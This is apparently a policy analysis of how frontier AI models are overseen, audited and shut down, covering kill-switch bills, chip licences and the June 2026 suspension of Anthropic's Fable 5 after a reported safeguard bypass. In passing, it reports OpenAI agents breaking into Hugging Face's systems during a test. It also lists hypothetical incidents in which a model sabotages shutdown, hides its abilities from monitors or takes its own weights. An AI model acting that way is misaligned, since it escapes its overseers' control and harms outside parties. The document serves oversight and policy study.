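Neither clock covers the time between the first sign of a problem and when someone recognises it. In July 2026, OpenAI found that its AI agents had broken into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's engineers had noticed some unauthorised traffic in May, but didn't understand its wider significance until an audit in July. Rosenbacke and colleagues don't claim that two months is typical, but these engineers worked for the developer and had full access. A 72-hour reporting deadline like the one in Illinois might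 not have shortened the delay, because it starts only when the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred.

### Who pays the reviewers and what they can do

| Reviewer | Who pays | What the reviewer may see | Power to stop a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government testing institutes | The government | What developers agree to share | None |
| METR at Anthropic | METR's own fundraising, under the plan for nonprofits | About as much as Anthropic's risk staff, with some exclusions | None |
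| Accenture's AI business, Faculty, at Anthropic | Anthropic | Less than METR | None |
| Illinois auditors, from 2028 | The developer | All materials reasonably necessary for the audit | None |
| California's verification organisations | Usually the company under assessment | Whatever the parties agree | None |
| Auditors under the White House accord | The developer | No common terms | None |
| Board committee under the accord | The developer | Reports from internal teams and auditors | Whatever the board gives it |

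Government institutes usually depend on developers for access, though not for money. For example, under an early arrangement between the American AI Safety Institute and the private company Scale AI, developers could volunteer for tests and then choose whether to share the results with the institute, according to Scale AI's *Scale Selected as First Independent Evaluator for US AISI*. An institute that receives only the results developers choose to share can't know how many bad ones it has missed.

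Embedded evaluators work inside the developer's offices. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk teams. It excluded customer data, legally privileged information and the design of its models. CNA, relaying a Reuters report, describes three levels of access. Evaluators at the lowest level carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those at the middle level get more information and can publish without approval, though Anthropic can require limited redactions, which they may challenge in public. METR is at the top level, with similar publication rights and employee-level access.

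These terms came out of a dispute over what outside reviewers could publish. Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over publication because they feared leaks of trade secrets. Details of how a company built a model can be both trade secrets and evidence of the model's risks. Being able to dispute a redaction publicly helps, but the public still has to decide who is right without seeing the missing text.

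Reviewers' financial ties to AI companies are another concern. Anthropic pays Accenture directly, and the two companies already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded reviewers shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. Anthropic has discussed having nonprofits use their own money instead of Anthropic's. METR can probably afford this because it raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, but smaller nonprofits may struggle.

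Even a well-funded team can be too small. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs calls the arrangement a real step but doubts that six people can audit a frontier developer. Large banks, by comparison, have whole teams of resident examiners. With access to everything an employee can read, METR's staff could spend most of their time keeping up with documents and never examine some parts of the company.

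From January 2028, Illinois will require large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year. California and New York also have laws on frontier developers, but Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that only Illinois requires an independent audit. The auditor and developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the developer can't make payment depend on the result. The developer must give the auditor all reasonably necessary materials, including unredacted versions of published documents, but may require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises and may restrict note-taking.

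The auditor checks whether the developer has followed the Act, including its own safety framework, and whether its internal controls work. A company with a weak framework could pass easily. If the audit finds that a company has broken its framework, the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one, but the finding doesn't give anyone the power to switch off the model. At the 2026 pace, a developer could release about five models between annual audits.

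California has focused on the quality of the auditors. SB 813 (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026) gives a state agency until January 2028 to set criteria for designating "independent verification organisations", which assess the risks of AI systems. The agency must also set procedures for suspending or ending a designation, for example over a conflict of interest. SB 813 does not require developers to hire one of these organisations before deploying a model, and the Office of Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, calls the framework voluntary.

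SB 813 may still give developers a reason to seek an audit. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed the agency's standards is relevant evidence, though not conclusive. A second law, AB 1405, creates a public register of AI auditors with standards for independence, according to CIO Dive. *California Closes Legislative Session with Significant AI and Privacy Developments* adds that people and organisations offering AI audits will have to register.

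The voluntary White House accord, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September 2026, has four layers of oversight. A company monitors its models during training and deployment, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an outside auditor checks the monitoring independently, and an independent committee of the company's board oversees the rest and ensures that problems get fixed. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reports that Trump called the accord morally binding. There is no government-appointed auditor or common testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, so two auditors could pass two models on different evidence.

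CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) gives the deadlines the White House announced in December. By 31 December 2026, the companies are to form their internal teams, hire their outside auditors and announce how they will implement their controls. They agreed to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027, and will "aim" to hold a first meeting of the board committee by the same date. The auditors may therefore start work before the standards they are supposed to check are in place.

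The board committee might have more power than any outside reviewer, since a company's board can normally order managers to withdraw a product. But the committee's members are directors of the company, so it isn't an outside overseer. If the committee and the auditor disagree about a model, the accord doesn't give anyone outside the company the final decision.

### Should embedded reviewers be able to stop a model?

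Embedded reviewers are likely to learn of a danger before any outside agency does. If their only power is to publish, the developer can keep the model running while the reviewers write up their findings and argue about redactions. Rosenbacke and colleagues also argue that warnings have little effect when everyone knows that no order will follow.

One proposal would turn the embedded evaluator into a supervisor. A concern would go first to a named senior person at the developer, then to its board, and then to an independent body, with a time limit at each step. The supervisor could block three actions: starting a training run above a set size, releasing a model above a set level of ability, and letting AI agents operate outside a sandbox (a sealed test environment). The supervisor would not report to the chief executive.

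None of these three actions clearly covers an ordinary chatbot that is already in service. A supervisor who found a serious fault six months after release could block the next model but might have no listed power over the current one. For ongoing approval, the list would need to include withdrawing a model.

The main objection is that a supervisor still depends on the developer for information. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) notes that Anthropic's February report relied substantially on non-public evidence, including internal tests and a survey about the use of its models inside the company. METR saw some of this evidence through other work with Anthropic. If a supervisor used such evidence to order a stop, the developer might be less forthcoming the next time. Employees might also speak less freely to somebody who could halt their project. Rosenbacke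 and colleagues use the Boeing 737 MAX to illustrate the danger of relying on a manufacturer to check its own product.

The proposal's first remedy is a common fund that participating developers would pay into, so that no company directly paid the people supervising it. The independent body running the fund would also take money from large investors, and no contributor could provide more than 20% of its budget. The cap means the body needs at least five contributors. If it had exactly five and one left in protest at a stop, the other four would have to provide an average of 25% each, which the cap forbids. The body would therefore need more than five contributors, or a reserve. The proposal also calls for two years of committed funding before the body publishes its first judgement.

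Members of this body would serve fixed three-year terms, and only a majority of the other members could remove them. The supervisors inside the companies would be protected from dismissal by the developer and would have to wait before taking a job with a developer. Every limit on their access would be publicly recorded, so a company couldn't quietly add exceptions.

The plan gives the independent body too much responsibility. Its five to seven members would judge only written answers about who controls a developer's decisions, without inspecting any models. Yet they would also define what counts as a complete technical review and decide whether to extend an emergency stop. They would need technical staff for this, or would have to rely on the supervisors whose decisions they were reviewing. Three of the four authors also work on tools for reviewing decisions, a conflict of interest they disclose.

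A contract offers only limited protection from dismissal, because the developer can withdraw from it. Rosenbacke and colleagues accept this and expect a law will eventually be necessary. In the meantime, they want investors, insurers, cloud providers and customers to make supervision a condition of doing business. They would also delay the power to stop training and releases until a set number of developers had signed, so that the first to join didn't have to slow down alone. If that number were close to the total, a single reluctant company could delay the power for all of them.

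Better pay and job security make it easier for a reviewer to act on bad news, but they don't help if the reviewer never receives it. Renewal can help if the developer has the burden of proof. The overseer could treat withheld evidence as missing and refuse to renew if the gap was serious, which would give the developer a reason to open its files even to a reviewer with no power to stop anything. But if the approval continues during a dispute over access, as Translarna's did during its own dispute, the developer can withhold the evidence and keep the model in service.

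## Carrying out a withdrawal

An overseer that withdraws approval from a hosted model still needs somebody else to switch the model off. The developer usually controls the model, but it may rent its servers from a cloud company, and many users may reach the model through another firm's app. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), a guide from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, advises officials to establish four things before they issue an order: where the incident is coming from, the least disruptive way to halt it, who controls that mechanism, and how to check that it worked.

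### From the order to the last user

Suppose a regulator finds that attackers are using a hosted model to break into power companies. Its order has to specify the versions, functions and customers affected, and set a deadline for the developer to act. If the order covers only one version, a fine-tuned copy sold under another name could stay in use. The developer passes the order to its engineers and to any cloud company that sells access to the model, and tells customers what will stop working. Advance notice helps customers prepare but can also alert the attackers, so in a serious case the developer may have to notify customers at the same time as it shuts off the model.

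| Measure | What the developer does | What continues |
|---|---|---|
| Restricting accounts | Rejects requests from particular customers | Service to everyone else, including an attacker with a new account |
| Restricting functions | Disconnects a tool, such as one that runs code | The model can still write code for users to run themselves |
| Reducing computing power | Gives the model fewer chips or limits requests | Slower service for everyone, including attackers |
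| Suspension | Rejects all outside requests but keeps the model ready to restart | Possibly the developer's own use |
| Full shutdown | Stops every copy it controls | Nothing runs, but the weights remain in storage |

Restricting accounts is the narrowest measure, but it can still affect many people. If an app sends all its users' requests through one account, the AI developer may not be able to tell which of 10,000 users is the attacker. The developer would then have to cut off all of them or wait for the app's owner to identify the attacker.

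Reducing computing power helps against only some dangers. If a model runs at a tenth of its normal speed, a hacking campaign that would have taken ten hours takes a hundred, which gives defenders almost four more days. But the same slowdown would delay a few pages of instructions for making a weapon by only minutes.

After a full shutdown, the developer should keep the weights and the records of what the model did. Investigators need them to reproduce the fault, and the developer needs the weights if the shutdown turns out to be wrongful. But someone could still steal a stored model, so it needs as much protection as one in service.

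The overseer can check whether public access has ended by sending requests to the service and seeing if they fail. This doesn't show whether the developer is still using the model internally. To find that out, the overseer would need server records or on-site inspections, and even these might miss a copy on an undisclosed machine.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917) in the U.S. House on 23 July 2026. The bill would require certain companies to maintain the ability to shut down their AI systems, and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order them to do so.

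The bill would apply to a company that operates an AI system, offers it to outsiders through an API or hosted service, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. The system must also have taken more than $100 million worth of computing power to develop, at American cloud prices. Personal, academic and non-commercial uses would be exempt. An interview in TechTarget suggests that few companies would reach the revenue threshold.

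The revenue test could also exclude the newest models if it applies to each model separately. A model released in June would have no revenue from the previous year, so the bill couldn't cover it until the following January, when the model might already be out of date. If the test applies to a company's whole AI service, the bill would cover a new model immediately. The Secretary, acting through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, would update the definitions every year and could settle by rule which reading applies.

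The Secretary could issue an order only after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. Covered incidents include sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut the system down, the system hiding its abilities or actions from a monitoring mechanism, and conduct that the developer or operator didn't intend and that caused at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage. They also include a loss of control, in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend, for example by gaining unauthorised access to its own weights.

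Lieu's bill sets much lower thresholds for deaths and damage than Anthropic's draft bill, but it requires an incident to have happened, while Anthropic's would let a court act on a foreseeable risk. A test finding that a model could help an amateur make a biological weapon would not by itself be an incident under Lieu's bill, and a newly reported jailbreak like the one that led to the global shutdown of Fable 5 probably would not be one either. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) claims that the bill addresses the problems behind that shutdown, but it is hard to find support for this in the bill's text.

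An order must be proportionate to the nature and immediacy of the incident. The Secretary could order a company to suspend particular accounts, end all user access, stop the system from processing requests, or shut it down. The Secretary must also consider milder measures (slowing a system, disabling one of its abilities and moving customers to an earlier version) when writing rules about what companies should be able to do. The bill doesn't list these measures among the possible orders, but the list isn't exhaustive, so the Secretary could probably order them too. If the rules didn't require companies to prepare for them, though, a company might only be able to stop the system completely.

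A company that received an order would have to preserve the weights and operating records, notify users where practicable, and confirm to the Secretary that it had complied. It would have to do so "as soon as practicable", which could mean an hour or a week. The department would then verify compliance through an audit, operating data, an inspection or another forensic review, and send Congress a report on the incident.

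The company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the order would stay in force. If the Secretary failed to decide within five days, the request would count as refused. Indecision would therefore keep the system off, whereas before an order it would leave the system running. The company could also challenge the order in a federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days. The bill sets no end date for an order and no procedure for lifting one once the company has fixed the fault.

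Violations would cost up to $2 million a day, or up to $20 million for defying an order, but only after notice and an opportunity for a hearing. A company with annual revenue of $36.5 billion takes in $100 million a day, so ignoring an order for a while might be profitable. The Secretary could also refer the case to the Attorney General, who could ask a court to enforce the order. The bill excuses technical defects that a company corrects within 30 days of discovering them. This is reasonable for a fault found in a drill, but it might also excuse a shutdown mechanism that failed in an emergency.

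On 26 November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast. Lieu, whom House Democrats had just elected as their caucus chair, wanted it passed before that Congress ended on 3 January 2027. If it didn't pass by then, someone would have to reintroduce it. It might do better in the next Congress, when Democrats will control both chambers. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) also report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Moran will co-chair a new cross-party caucus on AI safety with more than two dozen members.

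Senator John Kennedy's rival bill, the AI Emergency Button Act, would require a shutdown mechanism but leave developers mainly in control of it, according to Világgazdaság's *Piros gombot akarnak az AI-hoz, Amerikában már törvénybe is foglalnák* (2026). California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a kill-switch requirement about two years ago. The Indian Express' *What is a kill switch* (2026) reports that in September he told a panel of experts to consider one.

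### Unreleased models and tests

Lieu and Moran introduced their bill two days after OpenAI disclosed its agents' break-in at Hugging Face, but the bill might not have applied to that incident. Broadband Breakfast points out that the bill covers systems offered to third parties, while the break-in involved a model OpenAI hadn't released. The bill also excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing", and the agents were in an internal test. Anadolu, the Turkish news agency, also doubts that the incident would have triggered the proposed law.

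Whether the exclusion for tests applies is debatable. The bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and agents that have reached another company's servers are no longer in one. OpenAI could reply that the exclusion also covers "other structured testing", which the bill doesn't define.

The gap for unreleased models is harder to dismiss. According to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026), the agents used one of OpenAI's GPT models together with the unreleased one. The Secretary might therefore have been able to stop the GPT model, but not the unreleased one. The FRONTIER Act goes further. According to WLRN, it would let the Commerce Secretary suspend development itself, but only if the risk was catastrophic and imminent.

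Exempting tests makes sense because developers would have a reason to test less if every dangerous behaviour that testers provoked counted as an incident. Congress could avoid most of this problem even if it exempted only behaviour that stays inside the test environment.

### Who decides, and what stops

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, doubts that the government could use such a power quickly enough to stop a cyberattack. In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI*, he says officials are more likely to misuse it, and he worries especially about government control over a technology people use to communicate. He also expects companies to do only what the law requires and stop competing on safety, which would create "a sort of false baseline of safety".

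The sponsors had already addressed some of these comments in their announcement. They emphasise the graduated response, which should make officials less likely to shut down a whole system over a small problem. One of their supporters, Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, compares the bill to a car's brakes and expects developers who can stop their agents to win customers from those who can't. As for the false baseline, no law currently guarantees that a developer can shut its system down, so without the bill there would be no baseline.

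The bill's protections against misuse are weaker. The Secretary would decide whether an incident had occurred, choose the response, and hear the company's first appeal. A court could review the order later. But the bill exempts companies' nonpublic submissions from freedom of information laws, so the public would struggle to tell whether a stop was justified.

In the Lawfare article *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, Klaassen and Frazier (2026) ask who would order a shutdown, what it would shut off and when it would be justified. H.R. 9917 gives the power to the Secretary and lists the incidents that would justify an order. It is less clear about what would be shut off, because an agent needs both a model and a harness, the program that gives the model its instructions, memory and tools. In *AI ‘kill switch’ could shut internet*, the law professor Thinh Nguyen explains that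 a harness can be only 20 to 30 lines of code and can switch to another company's model if the first stops responding. An order to one developer could therefore leave a dangerous agent running on a rival's model. Stopping the agent would take orders to several developers at once or an order to whoever runs the harness, but that operator would rarely earn enough for the bill to apply.

Leaving the decision to the developer, as Kennedy's bill mainly would, avoids giving the government this power. But in *What even is an AI kill switch?* (Hall, 2026), Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, says that companies have incentives not to use a kill switch, even where one is easy to build.

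### Licences built into chips

An order to a developer works only if the developer obeys it. A hardware licence would instead stop the chips unless an authority kept renewing their permission to run. In Hall's article, Mark Nitzberg of the University of California, Berkeley suggests that each chip in a data centre could require a message from the authorities every minute.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes how such a system could work. The manufacturer would seal the AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor, which would handle all data going in and out. The authority would issue a licence with an end date and a cryptographic signature that others couldn't forge. The second processor would check both and block the computation if the licence had expired. Opening the enclosure would erase the chip's secret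 keys and could destroy the chip by blowing tiny fuses inside it.

The authority would have to choose how long a licence lasts. If a chip needed a new signal every minute, the authority could stop it almost immediately, but a broken network connection would stop it too. Petrie and colleagues suggest requiring updates about every three months. At that length, brief interruptions wouldn't matter, but a withdrawal made at a random point in the cycle would take effect about six weeks later on average, so the authority would still need ordinary orders for emergencies.

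Hardware licences are the strictest form of expiry, because a chip stops when its licence runs out, even if an official is merely late in renewing it. If the office that signs licences were vacant, whole data centres could shut down, including those running unrelated work. Petrie and colleagues suggest two ways to reduce this risk. Chips could require a licence only for certain computations, such as those above a set size. They could also revert to simple restrictions when a licence expired, perhaps a limit on how many chips can work together, instead of stopping.

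The enclosures would be difficult to engineer. They would have to withstand attacks by national governments, and everyone who relied on the system would need to trust the design and the supply chain. Petrie and colleagues think this could take several years. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes a 2024 proposal by the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, for chip licences. The technology already exists in some form, but manufacturers would have to make it much harder to circumvent, and countries would have to coordinate so that every cutting-edge chip had it. Slashdot quotes a proposal in which the regulator would renew the licences and the chip maker would administer them. The proposal includes the risk that criminals might attack the licensing system.

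Somebody also has to hold the signing key. It could belong to the chip's owner, a national regulator, or a group of governments acting together. Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that worldwide control over computing could be badly abused, and suggest requiring several major states to approve every rule. Even then, a chip can't detect whether someone searching for security holes intends to repair or exploit them.

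Simpler controls on chips are closer to being used. Lau and colleagues report that Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, will require some overseas cloud providers to verify where its chips are. Location checks could help an overseer find a data centre, but not switch it off.

### Copies beyond the overseer's reach

Nobody can recall open weights once people have downloaded them. A remote shutdown command would have to reach every computer that holds a copy. Users could block it by disconnecting their devices or, as Mondaq's *Kill Switches In Artificial Intelligence* points out, by modifying them.

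The AI Kill Switch Act wouldn't change this. As introduced, it doesn't cover a company that publishes weights but offers no API or hosted service. If the company also ran the model for customers, the Secretary could stop that service, but customers could move to another provider or run their own copy. The decision about an open model therefore matters most before its release, when a power to forbid deployment, which a House of Commons committee wants for Britain, could still be effective.

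Ending the main hosted service would still have some effect, because frontier models usually need many expensive chips and most people who misuse one couldn't run it at home. It would have little effect on a criminal group that could afford to rent the chips. Petrie and colleagues describe an intermediate option, in which a developer encrypts the weights so that they run only on approved chips. Customers could then run the model privately in their own data centres, but its weights would no longer be open because nobody could freely copy or modify it.

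National borders also make hosted models hard to withdraw. An American developer would have to obey an American order even if some of its servers were abroad, but a Chinese developer serving customers from China would not. Britain has less control than the United States because it depends heavily on American models. Its government rejected calls for a kill switch in September, according to *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences* (Hale, 2026). A British order could make companies in Britain block a foreign model, but the model would keep running elsewhere. Vermeer considers a shutdown in a single building or data centre technically trivial and a global one almost impossible.

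### Fallback or an abrupt stop

Stopping a hosted model abruptly is the quickest way to end its use, but it can leave work unfinished. An agent halfway through moving a hospital's records might leave some in the old system and some in the new one. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) raises this continuity problem for businesses that depend on a model covered by Lieu's bill. Some customers already ask for terms like kill switches in their AI contracts, according to TechTarget, but a contract can't keep a model available when the government has ordered it shut off.

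With a fallback, the developer sends requests meant for the withdrawn model to an earlier one. Users still have a service, but their software may fail if it relies on tools or long documents that the earlier model can't handle. The developer also needs enough chips ready to run the earlier model.

A simple calculation shows how much a fallback could matter. Suppose that switching a model off costs its users $50 million a day, while moving them to an earlier model costs $10 million a day and that model has a quarter of the expected harm. If the current model's expected harm is H million dollars a day, then the total daily cost in millions of dollars is H if it stays on, 10 + H/4 with the fallback, and 50 with an abrupt stop.

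| Expected harm per day | Leave the model on | Use the fallback | Stop abruptly |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 million | **$5 million** | $11.25 million | $50 million |
| $30 million | $30 million | **$17.5 million** | $50 million |
| $200 million | $200 million | $60 million | **$50 million** |

Without a fallback, an overseer that weighed these costs equally would leave the model on until the expected harm passed $50 million a day. With one, it would switch to the earlier model at about $13 million a day and order a full stop above $160 million. The fallback makes it easier to justify acting against moderate dangers, which might help if the overseer is reluctant. The figures are invented, and nobody can estimate the expected harm of a catastrophe with much confidence. The calculation also assumes that the earlier model doesn't share the flaw.

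Delay can defeat the purpose of a withdrawal. If the earlier model hasn't been prepared as a fallback and switching takes three days, the dangerous model may stay in use throughout. The overseer could instead order an immediate stop and let the earlier model take over once it was ready, starting with hospitals and other essential services. Regular drills would shorten the switch and show customers which of their programs wouldn't work with the earlier model.

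## The suspension of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026

In June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to suspend two deployed frontier models, without a kill-switch or licensing law to rely on. Anthropic disabled Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for all customers on 12 June, and Fable 5 returned to general use on 1 July. Customers could fall back on Anthropic's older models, which stayed in service throughout, but they had only hours to switch.

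### The executive order and the launch

President Trump had signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. It required the director of the NSA to decide, using classified tests of hacking ability, which AI models counted as "covered frontier models". Several agencies also had until 1 August to design a voluntary framework for giving the government early access to such models. Anthropic released its new models on 9 June, before either the threshold for covered models or the framework existed.

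Tech Policy Press found that the order's disclaimer of mandatory licensing was already in a May draft, although some officials had publicly compared the planned framework to an "FDA for AI". The disclaimer covers only the part of the order about frontier models, so it doesn't stop agencies from using powers they already have, such as the Commerce Department's control over exports. Another section expressly preserves those powers.

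Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Anthropic offered Mythos 5 only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive security work. It released Fable 5 to the public behind classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor each exchange and block requests that look like hacking. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company set the classifiers to block many harmless requests too, so that a user who got slightly past them would still be far from anything dangerous. Before the launch, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private firms helped to attack these safeguards for thousands of hours in total. None of them found a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of hacking abilities, but Anthropic said that narrower ones were probably unavoidable.

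*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (Axios, 2026) cites a source close to the company who said Anthropic had told the government about the release date several times and heard no objection. In *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (FOX Business), sources said officials had made clear that they would treat the release as the first test of the new order. Both accounts could be true if officials accepted the date but expected Anthropic to react quickly to any problem.

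### From a jailbreak report to a shutdown

Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, found a way to make Fable 5 identify software flaws despite its safeguards. Amazon shared the findings with Anthropic first, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026). Amazon took the findings to the government on the evening of Thursday 11 June. At least five other companies called senior officials that night or the next morning. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, spoke to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent.

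Officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5. An Anthropic source told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", which it didn't describe. The export-control letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). On this timeline, the 90-minute deadline had passed almost three hours before the letter arrived. The deadline seems to have applied to a request, and the formal order followed when Anthropic didn't comply.

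Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the letter. Bloomberg obtained a copy, and its report appears in News Times as *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Under the letter, Anthropic would need an individual licence "until further notice" to supply either model to any destination abroad or to any "foreign person" anywhere. Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties but gave no reason for the restriction. By about 10 p.m. users had lost access to Fable 5.

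Under the letter, Americans could have kept using both models. A "foreign person" is any foreign organisation, or anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident. The rule therefore covered a bank in London, an Indian student in California and Anthropic's own foreign engineers. Anthropic switched the models off for everyone because the rule took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time.

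The government apparently intended to force the models offline. Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) cites a US official's account of a call that night. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had realised that he would have to take the models offline, and Lutnick told him that this was the goal. Transformer suspected this at the time. Commerce has no obvious power to take an American model off the American market, but it can restrict exports, and a rule about foreigners let it remove the models indirectly.

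### Was access to the models an export?

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) privately tell a single company that it needs a licence for a particular export, effective immediately. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* identifies two authorities he cited. One is a regulation on exports that serve military intelligence in specified countries, including China and Russia. This regulation is a poor fit for the letter, which covered foreigners of every nationality and didn't specify any use by military intelligence. The other is a provision of the Export Control Reform Act that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

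Even if the models are controlled technology, it isn't clear that querying one counts as receiving an export. Under the "deemed export" rule, releasing technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. A Fable 5 user receives only an answer, while the weights and source code stay on the servers. BIS has previously said that potential access to technology is not a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside the export rules.

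Commerce could reply that rivals can train their own models on large numbers of Fable 5's answers, a practice called distillation, so access to the model does give away some of the technology. The *Harvard Law Review* essay compares these answers to object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. The deemed export rule excludes object code even though engineers can laboriously reconstruct source code from it, so the possibility of distillation probably doesn't make an answer a controlled release either.

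*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) was more sympathetic to the government and called its authority plausible. On one reading of the rules, a model's answer could be controlled technology if it contained information needed to build or use tools for cyberattacks, which would support a ban on some answers. To justify cutting off all foreign access, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's filters couldn't block those answers, which was the point in dispute. Rozenshtein also notes that the House of Representatives passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many members thought existing law didn't cover it.

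Legion Legaltech, an Anthropic customer, sued the government on 23 June. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) reports that the company relied partly on the major questions doctrine, under which courts demand clear statutory authority. A week after the suit was filed, Commerce withdrew the controls it challenged.

### The government's reasons and Anthropic's reply

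David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar, gave the fullest public defence of the order. According to Rozenshtein's summary, Sacks said a trusted partner of both sides had shown that users could bypass Fable 5's guardrails and gain the "operability of a cyber weapon". He said the administration asked Anthropic to fix the fault or withdraw the model, and used export controls as a last resort when Anthropic refused. FOX Business also reported that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that gave access to the underlying model's full hacking ability.

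Other officials emphasised Anthropic's behaviour. One accused the company of "recklessness" and said the experience had damaged trust. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access, "this would have never happened".

An official also told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that the models had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences, perhaps within weeks. Anthropic could patch a jailbreak and respond to calls faster, but it had no control over how quickly federal agencies secured their networks. Officials also reportedly feared that a China-linked group would gain access, though these reports rest on anonymous sources, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*.

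Anthropic replied that the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which essentially meant asking the model to read a program and fix any flaws. It had seen a demonstration in which the model found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities. A source close to the company denied that Anthropic had refused to fix anything. The two sides also disagree about whether officials could reach Amodei that Friday.

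Later in the month, Anthropic tested whether other models could do what Fable 5 had done in Amazon's report. Less capable models, including Anthropic's own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. In one case Fable 5 had also written code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw, and all eight models Anthropic tried on that task could do the same.

These tests are the most specific evidence that either side published, but Anthropic ran them itself while preparing to sell shares to the public. Anthropic has some outside support. Katie Moussouris, a security executive whom Anthropic had shown the Amazon report, called the government's response "way out of line" with the findings, and a group of cybersecurity experts told the administration in a letter that other leading models had the same weakness. The comparison with other models shows that the examples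 in the report were ordinary, but it can't show what a skilled attacker might have obtained by developing the technique further.

The government also ran its own tests, which it hasn't published. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks (S&P Global, 2026). If the government found more than Amazon did, the public evidence understates the danger. However, Anthropic says that researchers at the Commerce Department's own testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), examined both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. That assessment would be hard to reconcile with a jailbreak that opened the model's full hacking ability. But it comes from Anthropic's description of CAISI's opinion, and a US official told Axios that CAISI and the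 NSA had rejected the company's first set of changes as inadequate.

### How the models came back

Anthropic sent engineers to Washington, where they met Commerce officials on 15 June. After CAISI and the NSA asked for more, the company trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. It also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming. When the classifier blocks a request, Anthropic tells the user and sends the request to Opus 4.8, an earlier model.

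Lutnick allowed a partial return of Mythos 5 on 26 June. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes his letter, which removed the licence requirement for supplying the model to a list of organisations, to their foreign employees and to Anthropic's own foreign staff. The list had about 100 organisations, according to Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models*. Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time". Mythos 5 therefore returned before Fable 5 even though it had fewer safeguards, presumably because Commerce knew who would be using it.

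Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, lists the commitments behind the decision, citing a letter seen by Reuters. Anthropic agreed to look for security risks and deal with them, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick wrote that Commerce could reimpose the restrictions if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed.

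| Dates | Customers with access to Fable 5 | Customers with access to Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9–12 June | The general public | Selected security partners |
| 12–26 June | None | None |
| 26–30 June | None | About 100 listed organisations, as Anthropic reconnected them |
| From 1 July | The general public | The listed organisations, with talks on adding more |

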